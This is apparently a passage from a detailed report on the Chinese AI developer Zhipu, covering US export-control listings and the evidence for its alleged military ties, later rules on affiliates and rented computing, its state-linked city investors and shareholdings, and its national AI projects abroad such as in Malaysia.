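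The best public evidence for a closer tie concerns the institutions around Zhipu. In 2018 You Zheng, then a vice-president of Tsinghua, wrote that the university was building a laboratory for military AI on behalf of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Zhipu's founders, staff and early technology came from Tsinghua. But the university is very large, You's account doesn't connect KEG to the laboratory, and Zhipu didn't exist until the following year.

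Tang Jie's 2022 remark that researchers have to do some "national research" on demand is also consistent with the accusation, but it could equally refer to weather forecasting or medical research. The systems integrators' unknown clients could include military ones, which is a more serious gap.

The evidence against the accusation is also limited. None of Zhipu's identifiable customers is military, but a company would be unlikely to advertise a military contract in its listing documents. Zhipu's denial carries some weight, but it was general, and Zhipu made it in January 2025, before it was listed, when a false statement about its business carried less legal risk.

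Even proof that Chinese military researchers were using a GLM model wouldn't show that Zhipu had helped them. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for military purposes, but this didn't make Meta a Chinese military supplier. Evidence of Zhipu's involvement would have to be something like a contract, staff sent to install the model, or a version trained for the army. The US government may have such evidence, but it hasn't published any. Public evidence supports the claim that Zhipu's work could help China's military, but doesn't establish that Zhipu has worked for the military.

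### The replies from Zhipu and Beijing

Zhipu's reply did not say that it had no military customers or that its contracts forbade military use. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving out both statements, even though the omissions may look evasive. A company that sells through integrators can't be sure who its final users are, and in China it might be unwise to sound reluctant to work with the army.

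China's Commerce Ministry also objected to that week's US measures, repeating its usual accusation that the United States stretches the concept of national security and abuses export controls to hold back Chinese companies. The ministry was responding to American policy as a whole and gave no new information about Zhipu's customers.

### The Beijing institute and the developers left off the list

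BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to the Entity List in March 2025, together with eleven other organisations, several of them subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. The Commerce Department linked the group to advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users with close ties to China's military. The accusation again covered many organisations at once, but it included users' military ties, which the committee hadn't mentioned in Zhipu's case. BAAI, like Zhipu, said the decision had no factual basis.

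The two listings cover two of the three partners behind the first GLM models. Neither rule listed Tsinghua, whose researchers did most of the work.

The March group also included Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. The name looks like a translation of Chuangxin Zhiyuan, the company that received 5% of Zhipu in exchange for technology in 2021. If they are the same company, the United States has listed one of Zhipu's early shareholders alongside BAAI, and that makes it more likely that the shareholder belonged to BAAI.

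DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba weren't in the January rule. This is hard to explain if the committee's only concern was that better Chinese AI helps the Chinese military. DeepSeek released its R1 model four days after Zhipu's listing took effect, and R1 soon alarmed Washington far more than any GLM model had. Perhaps the committee had private evidence about Zhipu. Zhipu may also have been easier to notice because of its Tsinghua professors and government investors. DeepSeek was still little known outside the industry when the committee voted.

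In June 2026 the Pentagon added two other Chinese AI developers, Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The designation bars the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts directly with them from 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later. It doesn't require exporters to get a licence. For a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon, the designation mostly affects its reputation, whereas the Entity List affects what Zhipu can buy.

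The Pentagon's list also shows that the US government has no single standard for what counts as a "military" company. The Pentagon looks for companies that operate in the United States and have ties to the armed forces or to China's policy of combining military and civilian technology. The committee that listed Zhipu applies a looser test based on American national security and foreign policy interests, so a company can be on one list but not the other.

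### The affiliates rule

The Entity List traditionally covers only the companies it names. Zhipu keeps founding new subsidiaries, including one in Zhejiang in 2026 that isn't among the ten listed companies. An exporter who knows that goods sent to this subsidiary will end up with Zhipu still needs a licence. If the goods are for the subsidiary's own use, the traditional rule doesn't require an Entity List licence.

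BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which applies to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the Entity List. Such a company faces the same restrictions as those owners, whether or not BIS has named it. The rule adds stakes together, so it would cover a joint venture owned 30% by Zhipu and 20% by another listed company. It doesn't extend to a listed company's shareholders, so owning part of Zhipu doesn't subject a city government's fund to the restrictions.

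The rule was in force for less than six weeks. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Just before that year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

BIS did not say why it chose two months, but the trade talks with China are the likely reason. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its export controls on 16 US organisations for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that this implemented what the two countries had agreed in their eighth round of talks. The treatment of Zhipu's subsidiaries has therefore become a small part of a larger agreement between the two countries.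 In early December 2026 the affiliates rule was still suspended, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

### Closing the rental route

BIS acted against rented computing on 19 November 2026. This came soon after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

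Under the new rule, anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs one. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The rule makes an exception for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

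Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second:

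1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s would therefore need a licence to rent them all to Zhipu, but could rent out 500 without one. It couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the 1,000 chips between two linked data centres, because BIS counts linked sites together. The 768 A100 chips that trained GLM-130B in 2022 come to about 3.8 million units, less than a third of the threshold. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for a model of that size, but Zhipu's current models are far larger.

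Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". A data centre that rented chips to Zhipu in 2025 may therefore have believed the rental was legal and now be learning that BIS disagrees.

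This rule could affect Zhipu more than its place on the Entity List did. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in November, but that the restrictions on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. It gives no source for this, so the dates are uncertain. If the report is right, Zhipu was relying on chips abroad nearly two years after the United States had listed it, which would mean the listing had left a major loophole.

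The same report also attributes the delay to American developers becoming better at blocking distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. These blocks are the American companies' own measures, separate from the Entity List. Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The new obstacles affect Chinese developers in general, so Zhipu's listing is no longer the main difference between it and its rivals in renting computing power abroad.

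Congress may make the restrictions on remote access harder to reverse. The House has passed Lawler's bill, which would extend export controls to remote access. BIS can rewrite its own rules, as it did when its November document rescinded the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but it can't repeal an act of Congress. Senators have proposed other measures, including tracking chips after their sale and giving Congress a say over licences to export advanced chips to China. These bills were still pending in mid-November 2026.

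Zhipu could soon face Chinese export controls as well. On 16 October 2026 China proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The restrictions would apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when it provides access through an API. Zhipu now earns most of its money from its API, so the exemption would protect its main business, but its installations in countries such as Malaysia might need Beijing's permission.

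### Other lists and the way off

It is uncertain whether Zhipu is on any other US list or any Taiwanese one. The Pentagon's June 2026 update to its 1260H List added 65 companies and subsidiaries and removed 10, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client notice *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions that drew attention were much larger companies. Taiwan has its own list of foreign organisations that its exporters need permission to supply, and it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. A Taiwanese listing would matter to Zhipu mainly if it wanted its own chips made in Taiwan.

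A company can ask the committee to remove it from the Entity List. BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare, though a company accused of helping an army would probably need longer. The rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations from an entry, partly because the United States wanted closer cooperation with India on energy. In November 2025 the committee removed a Chinese organisation after reviewing additional information (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). That removal took effect on the day the affiliates rule was suspended, so the trade truce may have helped.

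Zhipu hasn't publicly announced a request for removal from the list, though it could have made one privately. The success of a request would depend partly on relations between Washington and Beijing, and the Defense Department could block it alone. Zhipu would also have to rebut evidence that the committee has never published.

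## State-linked investors and city governments, 2023 to 2025

Zhipu raised about 8.34 billion yuan in cash from outside investors before its Hong Kong listing. State-linked investors provided 53% of it, almost all after August 2024. Because they invested late and paid high prices, they held only about 21% of the shares when the company listed.

The table counts an investor as state-linked if a Chinese government body controls the fund's manager or supplied most of the fund's money. Sums are in millions of yuan.

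| Completed | Total | Main private and foreign investors | State-linked investors | State-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2023 | 360 | Legend Capital, Qiming | Hunan province 40 | 11% |
| July to August 2023 | 410 | Meituan 300 | Hunan province 18 | 4% |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | 609 | Capital Today 255, Ant Group 150 | None identified | 0% |
| August 2024 | 1,229 | Tencent 200, Lei Jun's Shunying fund 150, Alibaba and Ant 100 | National social security fund 95, Hunan province 54 | 12% |
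| November 2024 | 1,359 | Ant Group 400, Prosperity7 213 | Beijing 200, Hubei province 90, social security fund 84, Shenzhen 60, Xiamen 50 | 36% |
| December 2024 | 1,922 | Xinglian Zhaoji 97, Legend Capital 54 | Tianjin's Wuqing district 950, Beijing's Haidian district 500, Beijing's Daxing district 300, social security fund 21 | 92% |
| By the end of May 2025 | 2,455 | Legend Capital 146, Lenovo 100 | Zhuhai 500, Shanghai's Pudong district 500, Hangzhou 450, Chengdu 300, Beijing 200, social security fund 29 | 81% |

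The table leaves out the 2021 deal in which Chuangxin Zhiyuan paid with intellectual property. That company later sold most of its shares, including a block for 80 million yuan in August 2025, and held 0.23% before the listing.

### Venture funds, internet companies and Saudi Aramco

Until mid-2024, Zhipu's investors were much like those of any promising Chinese start-up. Legend Capital, a Beijing venture firm, bought shares in almost every round through several funds. Meituan, a food delivery company, invested 300 million yuan in July 2023, nearly three quarters of that round.

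Alibaba doesn't appear among the shareholders under its own name. Its stake is probably the 1.7% held by Duoxiang Network, a Hangzhou company whose ultimate owners include the senior Alibaba executives Wu Zeming and Jiang Fang. Duoxiang got many of its shares from Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which transferred half of the shares it had bought in 2023. Ant kept investing and held 4% itself before the listing. Tencent held 1.7%.

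Prosperity7 belongs to the venture arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It invested 213 million yuan in the round that closed in November 2024 and held 1.2% of Zhipu before the listing. The state-linked totals exclude it because they cover only investors linked to the Chinese state.

### The funds of late 2024

The first large group of local government investors appeared in company records on 1 November 2024. Shen's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* reported that Beijing's AI industry fund and funds controlled by local governments in Shenzhen and Hubei had taken new stakes.

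The December round depended far more on the state. A fund financed mainly by Wuqing, a district of Tianjin between the city centre and Beijing, invested 950 million yuan. This was the largest investment any single fund made in Zhipu before the listing, but it got much less attention than the smaller city investments of 2025. Two Beijing districts, Haidian and Daxing, added 800 million yuan.

Zhipu announced 3 billion yuan in financing on 17 December, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025). Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Raises 1 Billion Yuan* (2025) lists the investors as strategic partners, state-owned capital and Legend Capital. The November and December rounds total 3.28 billion yuan, so the announcement probably covered most of both.

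### How a city fund invests

A Chinese city usually invests in a start-up through a fund set up as a limited partnership, and rarely buys shares directly. The limited partners supply nearly all the money. The general partner often supplies 1% or less, but it runs the fund and normally decides how the fund votes its shares.

A company owned by Haidian district supplied 99% of the money in Haidian's fund as limited partner. The general partner also belongs to the district, so Haidian controls the stake it paid for.

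Two companies owned by Wuqing district supplied 66% of the money in the Tianjin fund, but the general partner is a private Beijing firm. Shanghai's Pudong district supplied nearly all the money for its fund and also left the management to a private firm. Each district carries most of its fund's financial risk and may still have influence over the manager, either through the partnership agreement or because the manager hopes to raise money from it again.

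Some governments invest still less directly, through funds of funds, which put money into other funds that then choose the companies. In January 2026, three such funds in Shanghai selected 17 smaller funds from 53 applicants, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The three planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan to the smaller funds, which had a combined size of 22.89 billion, so nearly four yuan would come from elsewhere for each yuan from the city's funds.

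This arrangement can keep a government's name off the list of shareholders. Nantong Municipal Government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) reports a local fund of funds' "strategic investment" in Zhipu. No fund of that name is among Zhipu's disclosed shareholders, so the Nantong money probably went through another fund. Any total for state-linked shareholdings is likely to miss some stakes like this one.

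### Why registry figures mislead

According to Shen's registry entry, the Beijing fund put in 465,090 yuan for 1.49% of Zhipu. That would value the whole company at about 31 million yuan, less than Meituan alone had paid the year before.

The figure is the fund's share of Zhipu's registered capital, an accounting base for dividing up ownership. When a company is worth far more than its registered capital, a new investor pays a premium, which goes into a separate reserve and doesn't appear in the registry entry. Zhipu's registered capital was about 31.07 million yuan after the round:

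465,090 ÷ 31,070,000 ≈ 1.5%

At a valuation of 20 billion yuan, the figure in many press reports, the stake would have been worth about 300 million:

20,000,000,000 × 1.49% ≈ 298,000,000

The fund actually paid 200 million yuan. Investors in the November round valued Zhipu at 12 billion yuan before their investment and about 13.4 billion after it, so a 1.5% stake was worth roughly 200 million. The 20 billion valuation applied to the next round, which began closing in December.

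Registry dates can also be misleading. Local media reported an investment by the Beijing fund in March 2024, and the registry recorded one in November. Both almost certainly refer to the same 200 million yuan, because the fund's final shareholding equals what it bought in the November round plus one purchase in 2025.

Ownership percentages also become outdated. Meituan sold no shares, but its stake in Zhipu fell from 8.26% in June 2024 to 4.27% a year later because Zhipu had issued so many new ones.

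### Hangzhou

In early March 2025, Zhipu announced a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan. The Standard's *Alibaba Backed Zhipu raises 1 billion yuan as DeepSeek heats up AI* named two participants, Hangzhou Municipal Construction Investment Group and Shangcheng Capital, and said that the Hangzhou government controls both.

Hangzhou itself provided less than half of the round's funding. The city's investment fund paid 350 million yuan, and the Shangcheng district vehicle's shares cost about 100 million yuan at that round's price. The city fund was set up in June 2023 and had registered capital of 10 billion yuan, so Zhipu was a fairly small investment for it.

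Hangzhou is DeepSeek's home town and wants to become a centre for AI. Verdict's *China's Zhipu AI raises $137m* reports that Zhipu said it would use the money for its GLM models and to support businesses, particularly in the surrounding province of Zhejiang and the Yangtze River Delta. The promise is rather vague, so it would be hard to say whether Zhipu has kept it. Zhipu did set up a large subsidiary in Zhejiang, and it already had another company in Hangzhou before the investment.

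### Zhuhai

Huafa Group, a conglomerate owned by the southern city of Zhuhai, announced a 500 million yuan investment in Zhipu on 13 March. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* attributed the investment to competition among Chinese cities to back promising AI start-ups.

Huafa first invested in Zhipu through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, in this case at the price other investors were paying. It lent 100 million yuan under a note signed on 26 January and agreed on 17 March to lend another 400 million. The notes became shares on 29 May, so a shareholder list from April would have left out Huafa even though its deal was already public.

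The stated purpose was to support technical innovation and business development for GLM, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Startup Zhipu AI Raises $207 Million Funding* (2025). That purpose doesn't include any benefit to Zhuhai itself, but by the end of 2025 Zhipu had two subsidiaries with Zhuhai in their names.

### Chengdu

Chengdu's terms were the most specific. A fund belonging to the city's high-tech zone invested 300 million yuan in March 2025. In return, Zhipu agreed to develop a model called "Zhipu Zhuge" for Sichuan province and to build a training centre and a research facility in the city, according to Mo and Goh in *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree*.

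Chengdu could thus hope to benefit from its investment both as a shareholder and through local jobs and computing capacity. Zhipu had founded a Chengdu subsidiary by the end of the year, but a subsidiary is easy to register, so this is weak evidence that the model was useful or that the centre was ever used to train anything.

### Beijing

Beijing's AI industry fund invested a second 200 million yuan in Zhipu in the spring of 2025, bringing its total to 400 million. Almost all of its money comes from a larger city government fund. Two general partners manage the AI fund, one owned by the city and one controlled by Qiming, a venture firm that was already a Zhipu shareholder.

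Zhipu was already based in Beijing, so the city had less reason than others to ask for a local office. It may have wanted to keep the company, since several other cities were offering Zhipu money and a place to expand. The two Beijing districts had similar interests. Together, the three Beijing funds held 5.3% of Zhipu before the listing, more than the funds of any other city.

### Shanghai

In early July 2025, Zhipu announced a 1 billion yuan investment from two state-owned groups in Shanghai, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang. Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) linked the money to Zhipu's preparations for a listing.

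Only half of this sum appears among the investments completed before the listing. A Pudong fund, with money from both groups, paid 500 million yuan in May. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* likewise reports that the first instalment was complete when Zhipu announced the deal. The second 500 million may have come later, in another form or not at all. Press totals that include the full billion therefore overstate what Shanghai had paid for shares by the end of 2025.

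### Local subsidiaries of exactly the right size

The clearest evidence of what local governments received comes from the registered capital of Zhipu's subsidiaries.

| Local investors | Invested (million yuan) | Zhipu subsidiary | Registered capital (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund financed mainly by Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | Tianjin company, founded October 2024 | 950 |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | Beijing Xingyao, founded September 2024 | 300 |
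| Hangzhou city and Shangcheng district | 450 | Zhejiang Xinpian | 450 |

Three matches are hard to explain as coincidence. Most likely, these investors asked Zhipu to commit the same amount to a local company. Chinese government funds often set such conditions so that their money benefits the local economy. Zhipu also founded the Tianjin and Beijing companies shortly before the corresponding investments closed, which fits this explanation.

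If this is right, cities invested partly to attract a business. Zhipu got the money but had to put it into a company that would hire staff, buy equipment or pay taxes locally, which restricts a developer that might prefer to concentrate everything at its headquarters. But Zhipu may not have paid in the full amounts, and a local subsidiary can sometimes spend its money on services from the parent company. Zhipu hasn't published agreements that would show how strict the conditions were.

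Governments and Zhipu also invested together in other start-ups. Jiang reports in *Zhipu, one of China’s ‘AI Tigers’, raises US$210 million* that Zhipu's venture fund raised 1.5 billion yuan from Zhipu and a group of state-backed investors.

### Who owned Zhipu just before the listing

| Government | Stake in Zhipu | Who manages the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 3.90% | Private firm |
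| Haidian district, Beijing | 2.05% | District-owned firm |
| Zhuhai | 2.05% | City-owned firm |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | 2.05% | Private firm |
| Hunan province | 2.04% | Province-controlled firm, mostly with other investors' money |
| Beijing city | 1.98% | City-owned firm and Qiming |
| Hangzhou, with Shangcheng district | 1.85% | Government-controlled firms |
| National social security fund | 1.66% | Legend Capital |
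| Daxing district, Beijing | 1.23% | District-owned firm |
| Chengdu high-tech zone | 1.23% | Zone-owned firm |
| Hubei province | 0.52% | Government-controlled fund |
| Xiamen | 0.44% | Legend Capital |
| Shenzhen | 0.25% | Government-controlled fund |

These stakes come to 21.2%. Government-controlled managers held 13.2%, and private managers investing mostly government money held 8%. If Huakong Technology Transfer acted for Tsinghua and kept its founding shares, the total would be about 24%. A few small shareholders whose owners are unknown could raise it slightly further.

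The founders' group held 33.0% before the offering and 30.2% after it. The group consists of Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin, Zhang Peng and three partnerships, and its members have a written agreement to vote together. Liu controls the votes of all three partnerships as their general partner. Those votes and the votes from his own shares gave him 25.2% of the total before the offering, more than all the state-linked investors combined.

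Half of the group's votes come from the 16.6% of Zhipu that two of the partnerships, Huihui and Zhideng, held on behalf of employees and advisers. The employees and advisers share in the profits, but Liu casts the votes. The two partnerships' combined registered capital grew from 1.2 million yuan in 2021 to 6.7 million before the listing. Without this growth, new investors would have diluted the founders' voting power much more.

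etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong financial data page, also supports these figures. It lists Liu with 91.6 million unlisted shares on the day of the listing, 20.8% of the company, which equals the sum of his own shares and the unlisted shares of the three partnerships. That total excludes about 10 million H shares that the partnerships also held.

### Votes, board seats and special rights

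Under Chinese company law, most shareholder decisions need more than half of the votes cast at a meeting. Changing the company's charter, issuing new shares or agreeing to a merger needs two thirds. A group with more than one third of the votes cast can therefore block decisions that need two thirds.

The founders, with 33.0% of all shares, would fall just short of the one third needed to block a decision if every shareholder voted, but could block it if turnout fell below 99%. The state-linked investors, with 21.2%, could block it only if they all voted together and turnout fell below about 64%. Neither group could pass an ordinary resolution alone at a well-attended meeting.

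Knowledge Atlas Technology's December 2025 announcement listed three executive, three non-executive and three independent directors. Legend Capital nominated one of the non-executives, Li Jiaqing. Another, Li Juanzi, is a founder. It is unclear who nominated the third, Wang Meng, so a state-linked investor may have had that seat. None of the nine was publicly presented as a city government's representative.

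Before the listing, investors also had special rights that venture funds usually demand. These included rights to information, to nominate directors, to buy into later rounds and to protection if Zhipu sold new shares more cheaply. The investors also approved Zhipu's annual budget. State-linked funds probably had these rights, but so did Legend Capital, Meituan and the other private investors.

The redemption right, which lets an investor make the company buy back the investor's shares under certain conditions, could have mattered most. State-linked investors had put in about 4.4 billion yuan, fourteen times Zhipu's 2024 revenue, so even a few of them using it could have caused a crisis. The investors gave up the right in June 2025, just before Zhipu applied to list, on condition that it would return if the application failed or took more than a year. The other special rights ended when Zhipu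 listed.

Zhipu disclosed no special state share, or "golden share". Chinese authorities hold golden shares in subsidiaries of some internet companies, where a 1% stake can come with a board seat and a say over content. Zhipu's city investors held ordinary shares with the same voting rights as the company's other shares.

### Did the US designation drive Zhipu to state money?

The timing is strong evidence that the Entity List did not push Zhipu towards state-linked investors. They supplied 92% of the December 2024 round, which closed before the United States listed the company in mid-January 2025. Their share of the money raised afterwards was lower, at 81%.

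The price didn't change either. Haidian paid 500 million yuan for its stake in December, and Huafa and the Pudong fund later paid the same amount for the same number of shares. If the designation had scared off other investors and left Zhipu desperate, the cities should have been able to demand a discount.

Some private investors also stayed. Legend Capital invested more, and Lenovo's venture arm signed a convertible note on 7 February, three weeks after the designation, even though Lenovo does a lot of business in the United States.

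The designation may still have had some effect. Huafa signed its first note only ten days after the rule took effect, and local officials may have seen support for a blacklisted company as patriotic. No foreign investor can be identified in the 2025 funding, but there was none in the December round either. The US outbound investment rule, which also took effect in January 2025, is a more direct obstacle to American investors than the Entity List.

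DeepSeek's success in January better explains the rush in March. It made AI start-ups more attractive to city governments, and Hangzhou had gained prestige as DeepSeek's home. The longer trend has more to do with Zhipu's costs. Its research spending more than quadrupled in 2024, and by December it was seeking investment at a valuation of 20 billion. Few private investors would invest hundreds of millions at that price.

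In August 2025, several existing shareholders, including Liu's founding partnership, sold small blocks of shares for 18% to 23% less than the cities had paid that spring. This also suggests that the cities may have overpaid, but it doesn't prove it, because second-hand shares often sell at a discount. Cities that expected local jobs and computing centres as well as a return could accept a higher price than a buyer who cared only about the return.

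### Does state money mean state control?

The argument that the state controls Zhipu starts with the company's dependence on these investors. Without the 3.75 billion yuan they provided from December 2024 to May 2025, Zhipu would have had to cut its research, find other backers or list sooner. That gave it good reason to keep local officials happy, even if they had no formal power over it. Local governments can also help with land, electricity and contracts, and Zhipu was selling to public bodies at the same time.

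It's also possible that the thirteen governments in the table would act together on a matter of national security if Beijing told them to, since their funds ultimately answer to officials within the same Communist Party hierarchy. But the Chinese government can already use laws, regulators and Party channels to give orders to any company in China, including one with no state shareholders, so buying 21% of Zhipu adds little to its power.

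The governments were rivals on ordinary business questions. Chengdu wanted a training centre in Chengdu, while Hangzhou wanted support for companies in Zhejiang. No single government stake reached 4%, and Liu could outvote all the government investors combined. Zhipu could also use one city's offer to bargain with another, since several cities offered money within weeks of each other.

Many of these investors could also expect a quick profit. According to *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025), Zhipu reached an agreement with its listing adviser on 31 March 2025, the same month as the Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announcements. The stake Huafa bought for 500 million yuan was worth about 870 million at the offering price in January 2026.

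On this evidence, state-linked investors influenced where Zhipu opened offices and put its money, and before the listing they took part in approving its budget. They did not have enough votes to control the company, and they are not known to have overruled the founders on what models to build or whom to sell them to.

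## National AI projects abroad and OpenAI's 2025 report

On 25 June 2025, OpenAI warned that Zhipu was making progress in selling AI to foreign governments. In the six months to 30 June, 18.8 million yuan, or 9.8% of Zhipu's revenue, came from customers outside mainland China, and one company in Malaysia accounted for almost all of that amount.

Zhipu calls what it offers these governments "sovereign AI", a term for models and computing that a government owns or controls within its own territory.

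### What Zhipu offers a government

A national project starts with one of Zhipu's GLM models, which Zhipu adapts to the country's languages. A model trained mostly on Chinese and English text may write clumsy Malay or misunderstand a local reference, and further training on Malay text can reduce such mistakes. The project also needs machines inside the country and local people to run them, decide who gets an account and keep the records.

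A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that wants to summarise patients' files could use Zhipu's own API or a national system. Zhipu's API would send the files to servers that Zhipu runs or rents, and Zhipu could change the model or withdraw it. With a national system, the files would go to a data centre in Malaysia, under the local operator's rules. The important difference is who controls the servers, though the hospital's staff might not notice it because their software could reach either system through an API.

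A government could also download an open GLM model and install it without Zhipu's help, so one that pays Zhipu is paying mainly for the language work, equipment and support.

Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) wrote in its 2025 results that it was exporting "national-level large model infrastructure" and exploring revenue sharing with computing companies abroad. In such a deal, the foreign partner would probably supply the machines and collect customers' payments, and Zhipu would receive a share. This is consistent with Zhipu's accounts, which list all its long-term assets, such as equipment, under its operations in China.

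### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI said in *Chinese Progress at the Front*, an issue of its policy newsletter, that Zhipu was offering infrastructure to governments and state-owned firms in Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The offer consisted of national language models, ready-to-use machines made with Huawei, and advice on governing AI. OpenAI linked the offer to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

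Carol Lin, a Zhipu vice-president, told a technology conference in April 2025 that the company had offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, according to DealStreetAsia's *Ahead of IPO, Zhipu AI partners Alibaba Cloud for overseas expansion*. The post doesn't mention these offices. Lin also said that Zhipu was pitching sovereign AI to governments around the world and working with Alibaba's cloud business to expand abroad.

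As evidence of Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state, OpenAI cited government contracts, work on national technical standards, and frequent meetings with officials, including Premier Li Qiang. Public-sector customers in China did provide at least a quarter of Zhipu's revenue in early 2025.

OpenAI also cited "over $1.4 billion in state-backed investment", which is much too high. State-linked investors put about 4.4 billion yuan into Zhipu before its listing, or roughly $610 million. Even all outside investors together, including Tencent and Meituan, put in only about $1.16 billion in cash. OpenAI didn't explain its figure. It may have counted whole funding rounds in which state funds took part, or money that cities had announced but not yet paid.

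According to OpenAI, the goal was to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European companies could establish theirs. OpenAI didn't cite a Chinese plan or an internal Zhipu document to support this. The nearest thing to evidence in the post is a remark by Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, that the company hoped to "contribute China's AI power to the world", a patriotic statement that the head of any Chinese exporter might make. Strong competition at home also gave Zhipu an ordinary commercial reason to look abroad.

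OpenAI also had a commercial interest in warning governments about Zhipu, though that doesn't make its claims false. Its OpenAI for Countries programme competes with Zhipu for the same governments, and OpenAI's post noted that some Chinese media called Zhipu's offer China's answer to the programme. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground in the global* described the two companies as rivals in selling sovereign AI.

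Press reports made stronger claims than OpenAI's post. Reuters (2025) reported that OpenAI had seen Zhipu make progress "in securing government contracts across several regions", and Quartz wrote much the same. In the post, OpenAI wrote that Zhipu "is offering" its systems to foreign governments, and it mentioned contracts only in the paragraph on the company's ties to the Chinese state. OpenAI also said that its analysts had a list of concrete initiatives in Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, Kenya and one unidentified country, but it published no details. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on China's open models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how the models are really used. For Zhipu, that means distinguishing between offers, signed agreements and working systems.

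It is unclear whether Zhipu replied to OpenAI. In its post, OpenAI repeated the US accusation that Zhipu advances China's military modernization, which Zhipu had rejected in January.

### The projects by country

| Country | Partner | What is documented | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Alto AI and Universiti Malaya | Memoranda and agreements, September 2024; launch announced by 1 January 2026 | National platform and training laboratory |
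| Singapore | Not named | Office, by April 2025 | Office |
| Indonesia | Not named | Joint innovation centre, by April 2025 | Innovation centre |
| Vietnam | Not named | Joint innovation centre, by April 2025 | Innovation centre |
| United Arab Emirates | Not named | Content-safety laboratory in Dubai, by June 2025 | Unclear |
| Saudi Arabia | Not named | Offer of infrastructure, by June 2025 | Nothing known |
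| Kenya | Not named | An unspecified initiative, by June 2025 | Nothing known |

The last column gives the latest public information, which dates from the first half of 2025 for every country except Malaysia. Some of the offices and centres may have closed since then, and Zhipu may have started other projects without announcing them.

The chips used in these projects are not publicly known. OpenAI wrote that Zhipu was using Huawei's Ascend chips, which would make sense because US rules prevent Zhipu from buying most American chips. But a host country could also provide chips it already owns.

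#### Malaysia

The Malaysian project began with Alto AI, a local technology company. In September 2024 it held a signing event for four memoranda and agreements, whose parties included Zhipu, Universiti Malaya and three other companies. The university's computer science faculty also recorded the signing on its website. A memorandum of understanding usually states what the parties hope to do, without obliging them to pay or deliver anything.

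The partners planned a language model for Malay, a platform for businesses to use it, and an AI laboratory at the university. Chan Chee Seng, a professor there, said the equipment needed to train a large model had been too expensive. He expected the laboratory to give the university some of the greatest AI computing power in the country. Some students would also intern for six months at Zhipu's Beijing headquarters.

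New Straits Times' *Alto Ai to develop first "BM Large Language Model'* (2024) opens by describing the Malay model as launched, but according to the headline, the companies have yet to develop it. The headline is probably right, because the rest of the article is mostly about plans.

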